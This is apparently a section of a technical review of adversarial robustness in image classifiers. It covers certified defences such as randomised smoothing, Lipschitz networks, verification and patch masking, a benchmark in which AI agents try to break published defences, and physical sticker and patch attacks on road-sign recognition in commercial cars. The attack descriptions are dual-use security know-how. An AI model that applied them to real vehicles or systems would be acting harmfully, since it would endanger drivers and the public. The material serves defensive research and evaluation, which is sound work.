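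Its headline score of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 comes from the randomised version of AutoAttack, which contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks. Habibi and colleagues ran several of the other checks themselves:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, randomised version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps and five restarts | 76.10% |
| PGD images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

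Square Attack did worse than the white-box attacks, as expected. But the transferred images did six points better than the white-box attacks, although the attacker made them without using the oscillator network. This is one of the warning signs in the procedure. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

The claimed accuracy should therefore be at most 70.59%, which is below the leaderboard's best. It would probably fall further if they took the worst result across all the attacks for each image. Their sweep varies the number of attack steps but not the perturbation budget, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls to zero when the budget is large enough, as it should. They also trained a version whose units start in fixed positions. Running all four standard attacks on that version would remove one source of difficulty, and an adaptive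 attack could then focus on the gradients through the rotating units.

Even if the score drops a lot, the remaining robustness would need explaining, because an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 0.31% under the same randomised AutoAttack, and adding the prediction stage to it made no difference. However, the effect is easily lost. When each pointer could rotate in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. All the experiments used CIFAR images, so nobody yet knows whether the idea works on larger photographs.

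### Using AI agents to break defences

Expert attackers are scarce, so AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can do some of their work. To find defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe defences. The researchers then selected 211 by hand that came with code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code no longer ran, even after a few hours of effort, often because it needed outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers.

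The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published ideas as short, clear exercises. For each defence, the agent receives the code, a working way to run the model and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, with the changes kept within a fixed limit (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This is a lower standard than a human expert would apply, since a defence whose accuracy drops from 90% to 44% counts as broken.

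The version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025 reports that an ensemble of the strongest agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises, 75%, but only 13% of the real-world defences. An agent's success on tidy exercises is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on research code.

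The March 2025 version shows where agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real-world defences in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and PGD succeeded on 11. The agent rarely recognised masked gradients or found a way around them. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

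An agent's success on this benchmark doesn't prove that a particular defence is broken, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence that a defence works. But the attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a defender can reasonably let an agent try before paying an expert.

The 37% figure is for agents from mid-2025. Nobody appears to have published scores for models newer than Claude Opus 4, and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public record of attack attempts, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since then, so current agents would probably break a larger share of defences.

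## Defences that come with a mathematical guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's prediction for a particular image. Failed attacks can't prove this. The certificate holds against any attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet, and gradient masking can't make certified robustness look higher than it is. Certified defences lower accuracy, require more computation, or both.

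### What a certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one image, one norm and one budget. If a model has a certificate for a photograph at ℓ2 0.5, an attacker may still succeed with a change of length 0.6. Cropping or rotating the picture usually changes it by far more than that, so the certificate gives no protection there. (Certificates against printed patches need different methods.)

Brau and colleagues stress that a certified answer is stable but may be wrong. If a model labels a cat "dog", a certificate means only that the model gives the same label to every nearby image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for at the stated budget. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the model may also be robust on some images for which the method found no proof.

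A certificate is useful even if the attacker has already altered the image. Suppose the model certifies its answer for an image within a radius of 0.5. If the attacker changed the image by less than 0.5, the original lies inside that radius, so the model would have given the original the same answer.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get ℓ2 certificates from any classifier by adding noise to its input. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the original one, called the base classifier, gives most often to noisy copies of the image. To certify an answer, the defender does the following:

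1. Make noisy copies of the image by adding Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify 100 copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Classify many new copies, 100,000 in the original experiments, and count the candidate's votes.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound p_A on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate's label. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. No other class can then have a probability above p_B = 1 − p_A.
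5. If p_A is above 0.5, compute the certified radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation only shifts the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. For that classifier, a shift of length r lowers the candidate's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 can lower it from 90% to about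 75%, and a shift of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the answer may change. No base classifier does worse, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The base classifier must recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but hides more of the image.

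### The cost of sampling

The number of noisy copies limits the radius, even if every copy gets the same label. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), and the largest radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)):

| Noisy copies | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

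Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less radius than the one before. Larger samples also tighten the bound when the vote is split. With 100,000 copies, about 90,300 votes are enough for a bound of 0.9. With 100 copies and 90 votes, the bound is only about 0.77, which at noise 0.5 reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.37.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti. A system that needs only a prediction, without a certificate, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and had at most a 0.1% chance of differing from the smoothed classifier's true answer. However, the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make the system refuse to answer more often by altering images so that the vote is nearly even. Even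 with 100 copies, a prediction takes a hundred times as much computation as running the base classifier once.

### Using a ready-made denoiser

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Denoised smoothing removes the noise before classification, so it works with an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and a public ImageNet classifier, without retraining either. Unlike diffusion purification, denoised smoothing has a certificate. The formula stays the same because the certificate treats the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier.

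The diffusion model removes all the noise in a single step, because extra random steps made it invent details that sometimes led the classifier to recognise the wrong object. The single-step picture is blurrier but closer to the original.

The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of each model in brackets. For each radius, it uses the noise level that certified the most images.

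| ℓ2 radius | Classifier trained on noise, 2019 | Ready-made denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At a radius of 0.5, ready-made parts beat the previous best of 57% by 14 points. At 3.0, they did worse than the best specially trained model, because heavy noise destroys too much of the picture for the denoiser to restore. Part of the gain comes from using classifiers trained on larger image collections. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, while one pretrained on a much larger collection reached 63.0%. Briefly training both on denoised images raised these figures to 63.8% and 65.5%, so this step is worthwhile for teams that can do it.

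The method needs no new training, but it is slow to run. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, certifying one of these small images with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a second network to set the noise level for each image. An attacker might try to change that level, so they smoothed and certified the second network too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. The method takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing. At most radii it beat earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image, but a fixed noise level can still be better. With noise fixed at 0.5, the 2022 method certified 52.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0 in their tests, compared with 48.0% for the new one. The fixed setting certified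 nothing at 2.0, where the new method certified 17.0%. A defender who has already chosen a radius should therefore tune one noise level for it.

Some researchers try to avoid sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports producing certificates nearly ten times faster by computing how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it considered. Such a large improvement needs careful checking, because a result about the approximation applies to the real network only if the proof also bounds the difference between the two.

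### Networks whose output can't change quickly

Another way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For ℓ2 perturbations, a classifier with a known constant has a certified radius of

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2)

Suppose L is 1 and the network gives "cat" a score of 3.2 and "dog" 2.3. The margin is 0.9, so the radius is 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64. The divisor is √2 because the shortest way to close the gap is to lower the cat score and raise the dog score by 0.45 each, a change of length 0.64. The network already produces these scores when it classifies the image, so computing the certificate takes only one forward pass and involves no randomness.

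It is hard to find a useful value of L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper bound, but in an ordinary network it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0001. A large margin is therefore not evidence of robustness unless the constant is known. Brau and colleagues show that an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

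Designers therefore build each layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Most use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Adding a penalty to the training loss pushes the weights towards such matrices but only approximately enforces the limit. A formula that turns any set of weights into an orthogonal matrix does enforce it, but adds computation to every training step. A third option is to change the optimiser so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. With all three methods, designers must also train for wide margins, because otherwise the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny perturbations.

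These limits have kept the networks small and inaccurate. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoided this problem in *LipNeXt* by using neither attention nor convolution. Their network mixes information across the picture by moving some of its internal values one position up, down, left or right, which leaves their overall length unchanged. During training, they update its orthogonal matrices directly, using a quick approximation that they correct at the end of every epoch. These choices let them train networks with one and two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had 32 million or fewer.

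On ImageNet, the larger network had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The best earlier Lipschitz network certified 40.7%, using generated training images, which Hu and colleagues didn't use. The improvement was greater at a radius of 1.0. A version trained for that radius certified 22.4% of images, about eight points more than the earlier network Hu and colleagues compared it with. But its clean accuracy was only 41.0%, and denoised smoothing had certified 54.3% at the same radius four years earlier. Accuracy was still rising with network size, so larger networks may narrow the gap.

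### How far to trust the guarantee

Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. This objection seems weak, because a defender using 100,000 copies can lower that chance to one in a million while reducing the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the chance of error allowed.

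Programming errors may be a bigger risk, even for methods that involve no chance. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and others that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for one Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common way of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to save time, can also make the constant invalid. The defender should therefore attack certified images too, because one success within the certified radius almost certainly means there is a bug.

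### Verifying a trained network

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network is robust around a given image. A verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take as the image varies within the attacker's budget. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the network is proven robust around that image.

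The ranges are overestimates that grow from layer to layer, so this often fails even for robust images. The program then splits the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and the program can treat these two cases separately. Fifty undecided units can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion, although good programs rule out most of them early. A complete method always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time.

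Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give a picture of the current limits. They include results for networks trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds allowed per image:

| Setting (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
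| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide network could be more robust than the standard one. If every unfinished case turned out to be robust, the wide network would have a robust accuracy of 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The unfinished cases used about 35 days of computing across all six networks compared.

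The competition includes a 138-million-parameter ImageNet network, but some of the tasks for that network allow only one pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they are tested with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Verification programs also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main ranking, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require programs to output proofs that others can check.

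### The gap between proof and attack

The table compares the highest certified figures from the methods above with the best results under attack at the same norm and budget. The results under attack come from MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 and AdvXL on ImageNet. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Setting | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.49% (57.19%) | 75.28% (93.63%) |
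| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 65.5% (91.2%) | 87.28% (95.51%) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 2.0 | 29.5% (60.0%) | 70.4% (83.9%) |

The gap ranges from 22 to 41 points. Better attacks may lower the figures in the right-hand column and better proofs may raise those in the left, but the models also differ in size and training data.

An ℓ2 certificate can also cover an ℓ∞ budget if its radius is large enough. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.43. The smoothed model that certifies 65.5% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore certifies at least that many at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. This almost equals the 66.04% certified by formal verification, and the smoothed model's clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher.

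Smoothing's ℓ2 guarantees are too small to cover the larger ℓ∞ budgets in common use. Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and covering 4/255 on ImageNet requires 6.1, but smoothing certifies only 13.1% of ImageNet images even at a radius of 3.0. On an ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change every value by less than one grey level or, by Cohen and colleagues' reckoning, change 100 pixels by 25 grey levels each.

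### When to pay for a guarantee

These certificates would add errors and computing time for almost no benefit to either company in the earlier examples. Users of the upload filter can crop and blur their pictures, and a dishonest supplier would disguise the part itself, so both kinds of attack go far beyond any radius a defender can certify today.

A certificate is more useful when the attacker can make only small digital changes and one wrong answer would do serious harm. Suppose a hospital receives scans through an outside network and uses software to decide which patients need urgent treatment. The hospital could accept the software's answer only if its certified radius exceeds the chosen budget, and send every other scan to a doctor. An attacker who stayed within the budget could then add to the doctors' workload, but couldn't change an answer that the hospital accepts automatically.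 A Lipschitz-bounded network would supply the radius with every prediction. Smoothing would need thousands of noisy copies of each scan, which is practical for a few hundred scans a day but not for a video stream.

Before building such a system, the hospital should measure how many genuine scans would go to doctors and how many certified answers are wrong. If most scans still need a doctor, adversarial training with a thorough attack test is probably the better use of the money.

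## Printed patches, altered signs and cameras on the road

The certificates above cover small changes to an image file. An attacker who wants to mislead a car usually can't edit the file, but could put a sticker on a road sign for the car's camera to photograph. A sticker can turn the pixels it covers from black to white, which is far outside the usual ℓ∞ budgets. However, the attacker can't control how the camera takes the picture.

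### What a printed attack has to survive

An ordinary attack finds the best change for one exact grid of pixels, which a moving camera never reproduces. Suppose the attack makes two of four neighbouring pixels eight grey levels lighter and the other two eight levels darker. From twice as far away, the camera merges all four into one pixel, so the changes cancel out.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe several other difficulties for an attacker. The angle and the light change as a car approaches. The attacker can alter a sign but not the scenery behind it. The alteration must be strong enough for a camera to record, and printers don't reproduce every colour accurately.

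Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this variation by including it in the attack. They introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method that researchers later used against randomised defences. It looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

E over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here t is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a change of size or brightness, or camera noise. The first term rewards a high probability for the attacker's chosen label. The second penalises visible differences from the original image x in the same view, and λ sets the balance between them. A pattern that works from only one angle scores badly on average, so the search favours patterns that work from most angles.

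Athalye and colleagues tested this digitally on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 random views of each. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of views. They also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image. The factory camera described earlier is therefore an easier target in one respect than a camera on the road. It photographs every part from the same angle under the same lamps, so a printed pattern would have to work under much less variation.

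### What the first demonstrations measured

To attack solid objects, Athalye and colleagues treated the rendering of a 3D model as part of the random change t. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of the colours painted on the object, plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to those colours is easy to compute. In simulation, they tried 20 target labels on each of ten objects, and the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average.

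They then added camera noise and printing errors to the random changes and printed two objects in colour. The classifier was Inception-v3, an ImageNet network whose weights they had. The table shows how it classified 100 photographs of each object, taken from many angles. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
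|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a bright printed patch to work in any scene, and no longer tried to keep the change hard to notice. They optimised the patch over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations together. In their best-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table too, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

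In digital tests, the patch worked much better than an ordinary picture of a toaster. Brown and colleagues suggest that a classifier that must give one label to a picture of several things learns to pick out the most striking one, and that the patch is more striking than any real object. The patch was less effective when they knew less about the target. It fooled a phone app whose model they had not used to make it, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

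The stop-sign study by Eykholt and colleagues came closest to road conditions. They attacked two small sign classifiers they trained themselves, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. To design the attack, they combined real photographs of signs at different distances and angles with synthetic changes, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. To test it, they first photographed the altered sign from 15 fixed positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Then they filmed it with a phone in a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier labelled the stop sign as the speed limit they had chosen.

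| Classifier and alteration | Fixed positions | Frames filmed from the car |
|---|---|---|
| American signs, poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs, black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs, black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

These results are for attackers who have the classifier's weights, and each figure for the fixed positions comes from only 15 photographs. The researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled each one the same way. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although both classifiers still mislabelled the sign at least 90% of the time.

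A car needs a detector, which finds signs in a whole street scene before reading them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a response to the work on altered signs, reported that those signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported an improved attack that worked on detectors. Researchers have since tried many other physical attacks, including ones that use projected light, shadows, sound, and clothing designed to mislead person detectors (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*).

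### A test on four commercial cars

Nearly all of this work used academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead tested four car models that people can buy, all from 2023 or 2024 and made by some of the best-selling brands in the United States. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested hiding attacks, which use patches on a sign to stop the car from detecting it. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

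One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, making five pairs of car and sign. With three published attacks, each designed on two detectors, there were 30 combinations. None of the attacks had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On academic models, two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third did much better than its published rate.

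The test cars drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon sun, at 5 miles per hour. An attack counted as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. When the signs had no patches, the cars displayed every sign on every drive.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
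| RP2, from Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and each worked on all three drives. None of the attacks hid the speed limit sign from that car. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in this test. An attack's success on one car is therefore weak evidence about others, and a low average success rate doesn't mean a particular car is safe. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all the manufacturers.

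The 6.67% and the 51.6% don't measure quite the same thing, because the earlier papers mostly counted single video frames and this test counted whole drives. Three drives per combination is also few, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. But all 84 drives in the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed, so the average success rate of those combinations must be low under these conditions.

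The low speed probably made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road, because a slower car has far more chances to detect it. A car starting 50 metres from a sign, roughly where the drives began, reaches it in about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour and about 4.5 seconds at 25.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

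### How a car's memory changes the odds

The number of chances matters because many cars store detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

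To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. If it succeeds with probability f₁ at the first moment, f₂ at the second and so on, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

An attack that works 90% of the time at each of 20 moments has only a 12% chance of success overall (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An attack that makes the car detect a fake sign needs to succeed only once, so its chance is

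1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

A fake sign with a 10% success rate at each of 20 moments has an 88% chance of getting into the car's memory. Wang and colleagues consider two to five moments realistic at normal driving speeds. With five moments and a 50% success rate at each, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and faking one works about 97% of the time.

Real moments aren't independent, because the car sees the same sticker in similar light throughout its approach. The 12% is an estimate for the extreme case in which the moments are independent. At the other extreme, the attack either works or fails for the whole approach, and its overall success rate stays at 90%.

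An attack's success also varies with distance, and the distance at which it works least often matters most. Wang and colleagues measured the attacks on academic detectors in bands of five metres, then estimated how well they would work on a car with memory travelling at 25 to 35 miles per hour. When the attacker had the detector's weights, RP2 hid the stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

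| Hiding attack, with the detector's weights | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB's designers also published an attack that makes a detector report a stop sign that isn't there. By the same method, its estimated success rate is 87.6% when the attacker has the detector's weights and 64.2% when the attack has to transfer to other models, compared with 12.4% for hiding attacks that have to transfer. Fake signs may therefore be the greater danger for cars with memory, but Wang and colleagues did not test them on the four cars.

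Sign memory can't explain all the failed attacks in the car test. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, while the car that both successful attacks fooled did remember them. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones for the patches to transfer reliably.

### Patterns that distort distance

Printed or projected patterns can also affect how far away an object seems. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. A car under this attack may recognise an object correctly and still brake at the wrong time.

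A stereo system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.3 metres apart. A shift of 15 pixels then means the object is 20 metres away. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 20 pixels matches equally well and would put it 15 metres away.

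The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger automatic braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the same error can occur without an attacker, since fences and other everyday objects have regular patterns. The university's announcement gives no success rates.

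### Covering the patch with masks

An attacker can change the pixels under a patch without limit but can't change the rest of the image. Several defences use this restriction to certify predictions against any patch up to a stated size. PatchGuard, one of the earlier ones, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. Restricting features to small regions also makes the network less accurate.

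Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, presented a method that works with any classifier:

1. Choose a set of square masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.
2. Classify the image with each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that gave a minority answer and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, return it.
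4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a picture of a dog as "cat". Most of the masks leave some of the patch visible, so the majority answer is "cat". When a mask covers the whole patch, the answer is "dog", and adding a second mask doesn't change it, so the system returns "dog". If another mask leaves the patch visible and the answer is "fox", one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer to "dog", so the system rejects "fox".

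This reasoning depends on the classifier recognising the dog under any pair of masks. To certify a test image, the defender runs the classifier on the unaltered picture with each mask alone and with every pair, which takes 666 checks for the default 36 masks. If all the answers are correct, no single patch of the stated size can change the final answer, whatever the attacker prints on it.

For a 224-by-224 image and a patch covering 2% of it, about 32 by 32 pixels, the design formulas give masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image. Using fewer masks saves time, but each must be larger, which makes the object harder to recognise.

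Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods in *MRCert*. The table combines their ImageNet results with those of Xiang and colleagues. VOT, a smoothing-based method, combines answers from many partial views of the image. The base networks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Method | Patch, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
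| PatchCleanser | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT | 2% | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| MRCert | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

PatchCleanser's network had 84.8% clean accuracy without the defence, so the certificates lowered it by less than one percentage point. The certificates for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes described earlier lowered accuracy much more.

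The main drawback is processing time. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image in its most accurate setting and 79 milliseconds in a faster setting that lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. A camera that records 20 frames per second leaves only 50 milliseconds to process each frame. *PatchCURE* (2023) therefore lets the defender choose a balance between speed, clean accuracy and certified accuracy.

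*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masking and reports up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover any possible patch. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree, the system returns a class that appears exactly k times. This rule seems exploitable, because an attacker who can influence the predictions under the other masks might make a wrong class appear exactly k times too. A defender should check the proof on this point before relying on the certificate.

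### When masks hide what matters

Masks work best on large objects that a classifier can recognise from any part, but a traffic sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of images. A mask near the edge led to an error rate of about 3%, but one over the centre led to 50% to 59%, because speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

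Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra training on masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The better network's clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%, while its accuracy under actual patch attacks rose from 74.6% to 85.7%. These attacks targeted the classifier without the defence, so an adaptive attack could do more damage. Using masks on a factory camera would raise a similar problem, since a mask large enough to cover a patch could also hide a crack.

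PatchCleanser's main results assume a single square patch whose size the defender knows or overestimates. The stickers in the stop-sign study covered several separate areas, so a certificate for one patch would not apply to them. PatchCleanser can be extended to several patches, but this is much harder. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify even one image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each covering about 5% of the picture.

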